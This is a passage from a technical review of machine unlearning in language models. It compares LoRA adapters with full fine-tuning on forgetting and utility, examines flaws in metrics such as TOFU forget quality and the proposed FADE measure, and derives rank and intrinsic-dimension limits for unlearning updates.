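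| NPO as the forget loss | 0.009 |
| No constraint on retain loss | 0.233 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 0.459 |

The adapter was the same in the first five rows, yet the score ranged from 0.009 to 0.823. Gradient ascent destroyed the retained knowledge, while NPO left almost all of the verbatim text in place, so unbounded losses did not cause all of the failures. The stopping point raised the score by only 0.04, but removing the constraint on retain loss lowered it by 0.59. How the method protects the retain set mattered as much as the choice of forget loss.

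The experiment used one random seed, and the alternatives used settings chosen for BLADE. NPO scored 0.638 when the same team ran it as a separate method, so its score of 0.009 in this experiment is weak evidence about NPO in general. The full fine-tuning result may be unfair for the same reason. The paper also reports that about 0.2% of parameters were trainable, but rank-16 adapters on all seven weight matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B would make that about 0.6%.

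### Was the number of parameters the limit?

If an adapter fails and then succeeds after a change of loss or starting point, the number of trainable parameters cannot have caused the failure. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, a rank-16 adapter trained with IHL from a random start did not forget the passages within the epoch limit. With FILA's starting point and the same number of trainable parameters, it forgot them in an average of 13 epochs.

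This reasoning is weaker for rank. FILA begins with a product $BA$ taken from the original weights, and training turns it into $B'A'$. The total change to the original matrix is $B'A' - BA$, which can have rank $2r$ instead of $r$. The sine adapter can exceed rank $r$ by much more. Both results are therefore compatible with the view that low rank, rather than a low parameter count, is the problem. ReGLU's penalty is better evidence against that view, because it improved forgetting on WMDP from an ordinary LoRA start, where the change cannot exceed rank $r$.

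More parameters might still help after these repairs. LoKU still did worse than full fine-tuning with the same loss, especially in perplexity. When Xiao and colleagues raised ReGLU's rank from 8 to 32, forget quality on the 10% TOFU set rose from about 0.0005 to 0.04. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, however, rank 16 already gave most of the benefit.

These experiments also provide little evidence about how small an adapter could be. The lowest rank tested is 4, which still means millions of trainable parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model. To find a limit, researchers would have to hold a working loss and starting point constant and shrink the adapter until unlearning fails.

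## Does a small adapter improve the trade-off or only forget less?

An unlearned model can keep more of its utility either because the method removed the forget set more selectively or because it removed less of that set. Supporters of adapters usually claim the first, but many of their results fit the second equally well. In Yuan and colleagues' TOFU experiments, LoRA also forgot less in every comparison where it kept more utility.

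### The forget-utility frontier

Most unlearning methods have a setting that trades utility for forgetting, such as the learning rate. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate makes a model forget more but often breaks it.

 Each setting gives one point on a graph of utility against forgetting, and the forget-utility frontier joins the best of these points. If run $i$ reaches forgetting $f_i$ and utility $u_i$, the frontier is

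$$U(f) = \max\{u_i : f_i \ge f\},$$

the highest utility available at forgetting level $f$ or beyond.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, summarise a frontier by the area under it. They scale forgetting from 0 for the original model to 1 for the retrained model (or another target, such as random guessing), and express utility as a share of the original model's. The area is 1 for a method that reaches the target without losing utility and 0 for one that forgets nothing.

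An adapter improves the trade-off if it keeps more utility than full fine-tuning at the same level of forgetting. If both methods keep equal utility at each level of forgetting and the adapter's run stops at a lower level, the adapter only forgets less. Comparing one run of each method cannot distinguish these cases when one run forgets more and the other keeps more utility.

Drawing whole trade-off frontiers takes a lot of computation. Shkabrii and colleagues needed about 2,400 settings and 2,000 hours on H100 graphics cards to compare seven methods, and in their main comparisons they trained whole models or selected layers rather than adapters.

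Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose a cheaper check. They mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}} + t\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}.$$

They lower $t$ until performance on other data has recovered, then compare how much each method still forgets. For a LoRA adapter whose product $BA$ starts at zero, as is standard, this means multiplying $BA$ by $t$. In their example, gradient ascent initially removed more and NPO retained more, but NPO removed more once retention was equal. *GRU* (2025) applies the same check at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance. Mixing covers only one path between two models, so with better tuning a method could still achieve a better trade-off than this comparison shows.

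### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on Qwen3-VL-8B

The UNLINK-VL benchmark, from August 2026, has matched runs but only one point per method. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind LUNE, introduced it in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* to test whether a model that forgets a fact in text also forgets it when shown a picture. They chose 250 recognisable subjects that the models already knew, including people, landmarks and films, and took facts about them from Wikidata. The retain questions cover another 500 subjects.

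The main results are for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. Liu and colleagues unlearned with text alone or with text and images, then tested each resulting model on both kinds of input. They used four losses: gradient ascent, NPO, training on refusals, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer an invented answer over the true one. They trained with each loss for three epochs, using either full fine-tuning or a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

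Full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA in all 16 comparisons, but it also retained less. Its accuracy was 3.8 to 13.2 points lower on the forget set and 5.3 to 9.1 points lower on the retain set. These comparisons come from only eight pairs of trained models, each evaluated on both forms of the test.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, when both unlearning and testing used images:

| Loss | Forget, full | Forget, LoRA | Reworded forget questions, full | Reworded forget questions, LoRA | Retain, full | Retain, LoRA |
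|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.6 | 82.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 65.3 | 57.1 | 67.2 | 61.5 | 70.6 |
| DPO | 56.0 | 67.1 | 59.8 | 68.6 | 70.8 | 77.9 |
| NPO | 45.2 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 61.2 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| Refusals | 48.8 | 60.5 | 55.4 | 63.1 | 69.9 | 76.2 |

With NPO, LoRA lowered forget accuracy by 24.2 points and retain accuracy by 7.1 points, while full fine-tuning lowered them by 37.4 and 14.7 points. LoRA therefore lost 0.29 points of retain accuracy for each point of forget accuracy removed, compared with 0.39 for full fine-tuning.

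Whether that reflects better selectivity depends on how damage builds up during training. Suppose someone had stopped full fine-tuning when the model had forgotten as much as it did with LoRA. If damage grows in proportion to forgetting, the model would have lost 9.5 points by then and retained 71.3%, less than LoRA's 73.7%. If damage grows with the square of forgetting, it would have lost 6.2 points and retained 74.6%, more than with LoRA. The published figures do not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

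In the table, full fine-tuning with DPO forgot 9.3 points more than LoRA with gradient ascent and retained 0.2 points more. It did better on both measures in all four combinations of training and testing, although its retain advantage was never more than 0.2 points. A better loss could therefore make up for whatever protection the adapter gave.

Some of the extra forgetting also depended on how the questions were worded. With NPO, full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA shrank from 13.2 points on the direct questions to 7.4 on reworded ones. The lead also shrank in the other 15 comparisons. A frontier based only on the direct questions would therefore overstate full fine-tuning's advantage.

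Liu and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning when suppression matters most and LoRA when preserving other knowledge matters more. This advice is reasonable for the settings they used, but a developer who wants milder forgetting could also stop full fine-tuning earlier. They also say LoRA better preserves general abilities, but the table they cite for this contains only LoRA runs.

In a smaller experiment in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, LoRA was more selective than full fine-tuning but left most of the forget set intact. Before unlearning, the model's scores for facts learned from text were 0.740 on the forget set and 0.762 on the retain set. Full fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers reduced them to 0.030 and 0.032, while LoRA reduced them to 0.546 and 0.725.

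The paper's own method, SMFA, removes the parts of a forgetting update that conflict most strongly with a separate update trained on retain data. Here the result depended on the kind of memory:

| SMFA | Text facts, forget | Text facts, retain | Image facts, forget | Image facts, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.116 | 0.578 | 0.222 | 0.285 |
| LoRA | 0.480 | 0.716 | 0.460 | 0.622 |

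LoRA was not consistently more selective than full fine-tuning. The gap between retain and forget scores was wider with full fine-tuning for text (0.46 compared with 0.24) but wider with LoRA for images (0.16 compared with 0.06).

### Stopping points and the 95% rule

Two methods trained with identical settings can reach different stages of forgetting. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. If both use the same rate, as in the LUNE paper's test of an older method, LoRA may cause less forgetting and less damage only because it has made less progress.

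Comparing methods after a fixed number of epochs causes a similar problem. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tracked several unlearning losses over five epochs on Qwen3.5-27B. Forgetting improved mainly in the first two or three epochs, while utility on related material generally kept falling. With gradient ascent, that utility fell from about 0.92 to 0.74. If full fine-tuning finishes most of its forgetting by the second epoch and LoRA by the fourth, a comparison after the third makes full fine-tuning look worse, because its third epoch lowered utility while adding little forgetting.

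Researchers also use different stopping rules. Cha and colleagues stopped each run on memorised passages once the model had forgotten enough, so readers can compare the damage at roughly equal forgetting. Zhong and colleagues instead gave every run the same amount of training, 300 steps. A result under one rule may not hold under the other.

To evaluate ReGLU, Xiao and colleagues discard every checkpoint that keeps less than 95% of the original utility, then choose the remaining one that forgets most. This amounts to comparing the methods' trade-off frontiers at a single level of utility. The threshold excludes collapsed models, and a model that keeps its utility by forgetting almost nothing ranks below any competitor that forgets more within the limit.

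The comparison could still be unfair under this rule. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, ReGLU's search covered 12 combinations of three settings, and two of those settings do not exist for plain LoRA. Trying more combinations gives a method more chances to find a good checkpoint. An appendix also describes the TOFU selection more loosely, as choosing a favourable trade-off, and states the 95% limit only for WMDP.

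Even on WMDP, the 95% threshold is less strict than it seems, because raw MMLU accuracy includes correct guesses. Zephyr-7B originally scores about 58%, and random guessing would score 25%. Keeping 95% of the raw score allows a loss of 2.9 points, which is nearly 9% of the roughly 33 points above chance. Shkabrii and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring MMLU utility above chance.

The perplexity cut-off can also determine which method ranks first. In one TOFU comparison, *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) reports that its own method leaked 46.8% of the forget material with a perplexity of 3.3 on retain data, while a competitor leaked 38.1% with a perplexity of 79. The paper uses a perplexity limit of 10 to exclude collapsed models, which rules out the competitor. It also reports the best points without any limit so that readers can judge the trade-off.

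Applying the 95% rule to UNLINK-VL's retain scores would exclude every full fine-tuning run, since the best of them kept about 90% of the original retain accuracy. LoRA would then rank first, but only because nobody published a gentler full fine-tuning run.

Comparisons in which LoRA and full fine-tuning happen to forget roughly the same amount are more useful, but their results conflict. LoRA preserved more general ability in most of Yuan and colleagues' runs on unlearning information about real people. Full fine-tuning preserved more in Cha and colleagues' runs on GPT-Neo-1.3B and in the SHRED experiment.

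### What forget quality misses

The trade-off between forgetting and utility depends on how forgetting is measured. On MUSE's news articles, every method that Shkabrii and colleagues tested reduced utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained model. When they measured word-for-word reproduction instead, their own method matched the retrained model while keeping 91% of utility.

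*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a more specific fault in TOFU's forget quality, which relies on fixed answers, including one paraphrase of the right answer, and does not check what the models would write themselves. Three of these researchers also worked on LoKU.

Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 1% of the TOFU authors. The logarithm of forget quality, where 0 is ideal, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but in their examples the model still gave the original answers word for word. When they computed the score with the original answers instead of paraphrases, it fell to −31.05. The model's probabilities for the paraphrases had moved close to the retrained model's, while its probabilities for the original answers remained high.

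The exact figures need some caution. The 1% set has 40 questions, and an exact test on two samples of 40 cannot give a p-value whose base-10 logarithm is below about −22.7, so Cho and colleagues may have used another logarithm or pooled several runs. A score of −5.03 fails TOFU's threshold with either base-10 or natural logarithms, so their example shows that an improvement in forget quality can be misleading, but not that this model passed the test.

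Forget quality also depends on how many questions there are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap $D$ between two cumulative distributions. With $n$ questions per model, its p-value is roughly

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

A gap of 0.3 gives a p-value of about 0.05 with the 40 questions of the 1% set, but about $5 \times 10^{-16}$ with the 400 questions of the 10% set. The effect appears in Xiao and colleagues' results for models that have forgotten nothing. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value for the original Llama-2-7B was −2.9 on the 1% set and −16.9 on the 10% set. A comparison of forget quality across forget sets of different sizes is therefore weak evidence of whether an adapter struggles with larger sets.

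### Comparing the answers that models would give

Cho and colleagues propose a replacement called FADE (functional alignment for distributional equivalence). For a question $x$, let $p_u$ and $p_r$ be the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to each possible answer $y$. Then

$$\mathrm{FADE}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(y\mid x)}{p_u(y\mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right].$$

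The first term is large when the unlearned model assigns low probability to the retrained model's answers, and the second is large when the unlearned model gives answers that the retrained model would not. Cho and colleagues estimate each term from 100 sampled answers per question. FADE is zero only if the two models would answer identically. Even retrained models differ from each other when their random seeds differ, so Cho and colleagues also measure FADE between them and use that value as a realistic target.

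One TOFU question is about the profession of a fictitious author's father. A retrained model has to guess. Three retrained models assigned probabilities of 15%, 41% and 18% to the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei". After unlearning with DPO, the probability was about one in a billion, and it was far lower with the other four losses tested. The unlearned models instead produced repeated words, unrelated text or refusals.

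Cho and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, DPO and the inverted hinge loss (IHL) on the 1%, 5% and 10% sets. All runs used LoRA for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. In the main runs, at rank 32, no loss brought FADE near the level between retrained models. With NPO and DPO, FADE often plateaued far above that level, while with gradient ascent and gradient difference it moved further away as training continued.

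Cho and colleagues repeated the measurements at ranks 4, 8 and 16. Forget quality improved considerably across the ranks for most losses, but they consider this improvement misleading without FADE. They identify no rank at which an adapter matched the retrained model. Because they ran no full fine-tuning, their results can't show whether LoRA caused the failure. The losses may have caused it, because none of them trains a model to make the guesses that a retrained model would.

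FADE suits requests to remove someone's data better than requests to remove hazardous knowledge. It needs a retrained model, and it penalises a clear refusal even where a developer would want one. It also has no upper limit, so a model that writes gibberish can score far worse than one that can still give the answer. A higher FADE after unlearning does not mean that the model retains more.

### Which earlier claims lose support

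LoRA kept more utility in Yuan and colleagues' TOFU runs, but it also forgot less, so the result is weak evidence of selectivity. Their experiment on real people is stronger evidence because forgetting was nearly equal. However, it measures forgetting by comparing outputs with the known answers, so a model can score well by writing nonsense.

Some of the evidence against adapters is also weak. Zhong and colleagues found a widening gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but they report only one point per method at each size. With DualOptim+ on the 10% set, LoRA was worse at both forgetting and utility, so it did not simply stop earlier on the same trade-off curve, though it may have been badly tuned. The SHRED result is stronger evidence because LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot roughly the same amount.

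Claims about better losses and starting points are most affected, because many of them rely on forget quality. IHL had nearly ideal forget quality on the 10% set and kept good utility, but after five epochs the model answered the question about the father's profession by repeating "the". This may be because IHL pushes the model towards the strongest competing token. LoKU's two passing scores, the sine adapter's 0.72 and ReGLU's passes on TOFU all need checking against the text the models produce.

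A forget quality below the threshold is still evidence that a model differs from the retrained one, though it does not show whether the model forgot too much or too little. LoKU's many failures on TOFU therefore count against the claim that it matches retraining, but they do not show that its adapters were too small to forget.

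## What a minimum number of trainable parameters could mean

Unlearning in general has no minimum number of trainable parameters. An adapter can be too small for a particular unlearning task, but how many parameters it needs depends on what the model should forget, how researchers test for success, which weights they train and how long they train them.

### Four choices that change the answer

Whether an adapter counts as large enough can depend entirely on the test for success. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, trained rank-64 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to forget 5% of the TOFU authors. Extraction strength, which measures how much of the end of the original answer the model still reproduces exactly, fell from 0.96 to 0. By that test, rank 64 was enough. But the same model failed on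 forget quality, which measures how closely its behavior matches that of a model retrained without those authors. It scored about 0.000001, far below TOFU's threshold of 0.05. The failure is unsurprising, since Ju and colleagues trained the model to refuse politely and a retrained model would guess.

The minimum also depends on the forget set. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) finds that a few directions in a retrained image classifier's features separate a whole forgotten class from the other images well, but separate individually chosen images much less well. Changing only a few directions may therefore be enough to forget a class but not scattered examples.

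Which weights are trained can matter more than how many. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, consider adapting a network with random weights to match a given one-layer network. If the random network has 10 layers of width 100, LoRA adapters on every layer can match the target exactly with 20,000 trainable parameters. Training all 90,000 weights in the last nine layers almost never can, whatever values they take. The frozen first layer can produce the same output for inputs that the target network distinguishes, and later layers then can't tell those inputs apart.

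The minimum also depends on the training budget. Within Cha and colleagues' epoch limit, a rank-16 adapter on GPT-Neo-1.3B appeared too small when it was initialized randomly, but not when it had a better initialization.

### Intrinsic dimension

Researchers who study ordinary training have a standard measure of how few parameters a task needs, called its intrinsic dimension. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with a toy problem that has 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These 10 constraints leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension is 1,000 minus 990, or 10.

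Nobody can count the constraints in a real neural network, so Li and colleagues estimate the number by training in random subspaces. They write the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Rz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $R$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ contains the only $d$ trainable numbers. They then raise $d$ until training succeeds. The method works because a large enough random subspace almost always meets a flat set of solutions. In three dimensions, for example, a random plane almost always crosses a given line, while a random line almost always misses it.

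They count a run as successful if it reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and call the smallest dimension that succeeds $d_{90}$. They also tried requiring 100%, but the result was unstable because matching a very well-tuned network could take nearly all of its parameters, while in other cases the restriction slightly improved performance and far fewer were needed.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. Their two main tasks were to judge whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing. The table combines results from both papers:

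| Task | Network | Parameters | $d_{90}$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Small fully connected | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Recognising digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| Recognising digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| Memorising random labels for MNIST images | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 | 20% |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 | Over 40% |
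| MRPC | RoBERTa-Large | About 355 million | 207 | 0.00006% |
| QQP | RoBERTa-Large | About 355 million | 774 | 0.0002% |

The language-model figures are very low, partly because pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs for these tasks. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a model from scratch, $d_{90}$ kept falling as pretraining continued. The 90% rule is also lenient here, because both tasks are yes-or-no questions and a model that had learned nothing could get at least half of them right. But a random subspace is a poor choice of directions, so the true minimum is probably even lower.

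These results are a reason not to look for a universal minimum percentage. Li and colleagues trained 20 fully connected networks on MNIST. The networks' sizes varied by a factor of 24, but $d_{90}$ varied by a factor of only 1.33. Because the required number of parameters stayed about the same, the required percentage was much lower in the larger networks. Among pretrained language models, even the required number tended to fall as models grew. BERT-Base, which is smaller than RoBERTa-Large, needed 1,608 parameters for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP.

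The result for random labels may be the most relevant to forgetting. A network can recognise digits by learning rules that apply to every image, but it has to memorise random labels one by one. Memorising 50,000 of them took about 3.8 trainable parameters per label. If unlearning behaves similarly, teaching a model a general rule, such as refusing all questions about a person, should take few trainable parameters, while teaching it a different new answer to every question should take more as the forget set grows.

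### A version for unlearning

Ordinary intrinsic dimension uses one measure of performance, but unlearning needs two. Let $F$ be forgetting and $U$ utility on Shkabrii and colleagues' scales, where $F = 1$ matches the retrained model (or random guessing, for hazardous knowledge) and $U = 1$ matches the original model's utility. An unlearning version of $d_{90}$ is

$$d_{90}^{\,\mathrm{unlearn}} = \min\{d : \text{training in a random } d\text{-dimensional subspace gives } 0.9 \le F \le 1.1 \text{ and } U \ge 0.9\}.$$

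Both conditions are necessary. With no trainable parameters, the model keeps all its utility and forgets nothing. With one parameter, training can make the model forget everything, because moving the weights far enough in almost any direction turns its output into gibberish. The upper limit on $F$ rules out models that forget more than retraining would.

The reference could instead be full fine-tuning, as in the original definition. But full fine-tuning sometimes ruins a model during unlearning, and 90% of a ruined model's forgetting would not be a useful target.

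The subspace also has to be random, or at least chosen by a stated rule, because otherwise the minimum is always one. Anyone who already has a successfully unlearned model with weights $\theta^*$ can write $\theta = \theta_0 + c(\theta^* - \theta_0)$ and train only $c$. The fixed direction then contains all the information about what to forget, and $c$ only sets how far to move. FILA and ReGLU do something less extreme when they use the forget set to initialize an adapter, so their parameter counts also leave out some of the information they use.

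For LoRA, one can search over the rank instead. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) defines a LoRA-based intrinsic dimension as the smallest rank at which some pair of matrices $A$ and $B$ comes within a chosen tolerance of the target loss. Training may fail to find such a pair even when one exists, so the minimum rank measured in an experiment can be higher than the theoretical one.

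### The rank that a single layer needs

For a single linear layer, one can calculate the smallest possible rank exactly. Let the columns of $X_f$ be the layer's inputs on the forget set and those of $X_r$ its inputs on the retain set. Let the columns of $T$ be the desired changes to the layer's outputs on the forget set. The weight change $\Delta W$ has to satisfy

$$\Delta W X_f = T, \qquad \Delta W X_r = 0.$$

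Let $P$ be the matrix that removes from any input the part that lies in the span of the retain inputs. If the columns of $PX_f$ are linearly independent, then

$$\Delta W = T(PX_f)^{+}$$

meets both conditions, where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse. Retain inputs have no effect because they are orthogonal to every column of $PX_f$. Forget inputs have the right effect because $(PX_f)^{+}X_f$ is the identity matrix. The rank of this solution is at most the rank of $T$. No solution can have a lower rank, because multiplying $\Delta W$ by $X_f$ cannot raise its rank. The minimum is therefore exactly $\operatorname{rank}(T)$.

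Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs, where the outputs are scores for the answers "Lima", "Cairo" and "I don't know". There is one retain input and there are two forget inputs:

$$x_r = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Removing the retain direction sets the first entry of each input to zero, which leaves two independent forget directions. Suppose the model should add 5 to the score of "I don't know" for both forget inputs. Alternatively, suppose a retrained model would guess "Lima" for one and "Cairo" for the other, and the layer should add 5 to each of those scores. The two weight changes are

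$$\Delta W_{\text{don't know}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&5&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{retrained}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&5&0\\0&0&5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The change towards "I don't know" has rank 1, and it would still have rank 1 for a thousand forget inputs if the change were the same for every question. The change towards the retrained model's answers has rank 2, and more questions with unrelated answers could raise the rank further. If matching the retrained model happened to require the same change for both inputs, rank 1 would be enough.

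Rank 1 is enough for refusals only because the change is the same for both inputs. If their original scores differ and their final scores must be identical, the changes must differ and may need rank 2. Adding a large score to "I don't know" hides the old answers but doesn't change the differences between their scores, so this forgetting may not last.

Some failures in this setting have nothing to do with rank. If a forget input lies entirely in the span of the retain inputs, its output cannot change without changing a retain output, even with full fine-tuning of the layer. If it lies almost in that span, the rank stays the same but the update has to be much larger. If $x_1 = (1, 0.01, 0)$, for example, the 5 in the "I don't know" row has to become 500. This would change the score of an input such as $(1, 0.02, 0)$ by 10, even if that input should be left alone but was missing from the retain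 sample. A higher rank would not prevent this damage, though an experimenter might blame low rank for it.

A real retain set can easily span all 4,096 input directions of a layer, leaving nothing for $\Delta W$ to use. Practical methods therefore protect only the most important retain directions. Ju and colleagues protect at most 128 directions per matrix, by multiplying an ordinary LoRA update by a projection:

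$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BAP.$$

Without the projection, model utility fell from 0.69 to 0.61, although the number of trainable parameters was the same and extraction strength was still zero. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* combines a similar projection with low-rank matrices, but its statement that a low rank is enough is a hypothesis.

### How the rank can grow with the forget set

The rank of $T$ cannot exceed the number of forget inputs. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) argues similarly that removing a few facts should barely affect a model's capacity, because a few examples span only a few directions out of thousands.

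Requiring a match with retraining does not necessarily raise this limit. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, derive an unlearning formula for least-squares regression that gives exactly the retrained solution if it uses all the retained data. Written for a layer with many outputs, each fitted by its own regression, it is

$$\Delta W = -(Y_f - WX_f)\,X_f^\top\left(X_rX_r^\top\right)^{-1},$$

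where $Y_f$ contains the correct outputs for the forget set. Each forget example contributes one column to $Y_f - WX_f$, the layer's errors on those examples, so deleting eight examples takes an update of rank 8 at most. The formula needs retain inputs that span every direction, which is precisely the case in which the condition $\Delta W X_r = 0$ allows no change. Retraining gets around this because it may slightly change the outputs on retained data.

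Each token in a text gives every layer another input, so a language model produces far more forget inputs than there are examples. *RepSelect* (2026) writes the gradient update for a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token. The tokens in TOFU's 10% forget set could easily outnumber a layer's 4,096 dimensions. If they do, the limit rules out nothing, and the rank that unlearning needs depends on how many of the changes share directions.

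For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains 8,192 parameters per unit of rank. The table includes ranks 40 and 400, which would provide one direction per question in TOFU's 1% and 10% sets, respectively.

| Rank | Trainable parameters | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 327,680 | 2.0% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| 400 | 3,276,800 | 19.5% |

These are shares of one matrix. The share of the whole model depends on which matrices the experimenter adapts. In Llama-2-7B, a rank-1 adapter on a single such matrix trains about 0.0001% as many parameters as the model has, while rank-1 adapters on all seven matrices in every layer train about 0.04%.

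### Approximating a full update

An adapter below the required rank can still come close. Suppose full fine-tuning changes a matrix by $\Delta W^*$, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give the strength of the change in each of its main directions. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best approximation of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ strongest directions, and its squared error is

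$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(M)\le r}\lVert \Delta W^* - M\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2.$$

If an update has singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1, the best rank-1 approximation leaves 23% of its squared size unexplained, and the best rank-2 approximation leaves 4%. If the four singular values were equal, rank 2 would leave half. The error usually falls gradually as rank increases, so the minimum rank depends on how much error is acceptable.

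A small error in the weights does not guarantee a small error in behaviour. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, gives the example of an update whose strongest direction never affects the inputs that occur in the task. The Eckart–Young approximation would still use its first unit of rank on that direction. Conangla Planes therefore weights the update by the inputs that the task uses, and derives upper and lower limits on how closely each rank can reproduce a target attention pattern. For unlearning, the weighting would have to include both forget and retain inputs.

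The limits can be very loose. With one plausible set of constants, the upper limit is up to 20,000 times the lower one. Both limits also cover only attention probabilities, not the model's final answers.

Conangla Planes also proves that extreme probabilities can reduce the required rank. Once one score is far above the rest, the softmax function gives almost the same probabilities whatever the exact scores are. In one constructed family of attention patterns, matching $k$ sets of finite scores takes rank $k$, but approaching their extreme limit takes only about two thirds of $k$. By analogy, producing a near-certain refusal might take a lower rank than matching a retrained model's uncertain guesses, though the theorem does not cover a model's final answers.

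These calculations all take the full update as the target, but an adapter does not have to reproduce it. Full fine-tuning finds one of many possible solutions, and another may have a much lower rank. A large Eckart–Young error therefore shows only that an adapter cannot closely approximate one particular update, and the adapter may still be able to unlearn.

### What changes in a deep network

Stacking layers lets small ranks add up. Zeng and Lee prove this for a network of $L$ linear layers with a rank-$R$ adapter on each. Let $E$ be the difference between the target matrix and the product of the frozen ones. Under mild conditions, the smallest possible error, measured by the most it can stretch any input, is

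$$\sigma_{RL+1}(E).$$

This is the error that a single adapter of rank $RL$ would leave, so rank-1 adapters on 32 layers can together make a change of rank 32. In a deep model, each adapter may therefore need a lower rank than the one calculated for a single layer.

Nonlinear networks have weaker guarantees. For fully connected networks, Zeng and Lee show that LoRA can reproduce a target exactly if its rank is at least the width times the ratio of the target's depth to the frozen network's depth. This rank is small if the target is much shallower, but a retrained model has the same depth as the original, so the formula gives a rank equal to the full width. For transformers of equal size, the general guarantee requires a rank of half the embedding size, which is 2,048 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. At that rank, LoRA no longer saves any parameters.

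The required rank is lower if the weight differences between the two models have a low rank. Retraining may not produce low-rank differences, because it can change every weight slightly in unrelated ways. But unlearning doesn't require an exact match, and the guaranteed ranks are sufficient rather than necessary. In Zeng and Lee's experiments with small nonlinear networks, adapters trained by gradient descent had lower errors at small ranks than the adapters constructed in the proof.

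Yang and colleagues describe a more optimistic result in their review of LoRA. If fine-tuning changes a model so little that its outputs depend almost linearly on the weights, then full fine-tuning on $N$ examples has a solution of rank about $\sqrt{N}$ or less. That limit is about 20 for 400 forget questions, and about 63 if TOFU's other 3,600 questions are included as a retain set. These figures are only rough guides, because the result counts examples, whereas a language model predicts many tokens in each answer. Unlearning may also change a model too much for the linear approximation to hold.

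Training may not find a good low-rank solution even when one exists. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) proves that low-rank optimal solutions exist for certain regularised losses, with limits that depend on the network's narrowest points rather than its parameter count. It also shows that training can get stuck in poor local minima. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) analyses training and derives the final loss for each rank, though not for any specific neural network.

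In *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a broader theoretical case for full fine-tuning. They prove that it can reach every model that a parameter-efficient method can, and more, but their proof doesn't establish a minimum adapter size.

Another of their theorems limits how far an adapter can move a model's output. They interpret this as a limit set by the number of trainable parameters, but the formula contains the norm of the adapter's weights, not their number. One large weight can have a greater norm than a million tiny ones. They also argue that beyond a critical rank, more parameters bring little benefit, but this rank has to be found by experiment for each task.

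The claim that full fine-tuning gains more from each extra training example rests on an error bound that grows with the number of trainable parameters. The bound for full fine-tuning falls faster as examples are added because it starts higher, so the argument does not show that full fine-tuning ends up with a lower error.

### Information that the model must store

A different kind of minimum concerns what a model must have memorized for unlearning to work correctly. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies algorithms that receive only the trained model and the forget set.

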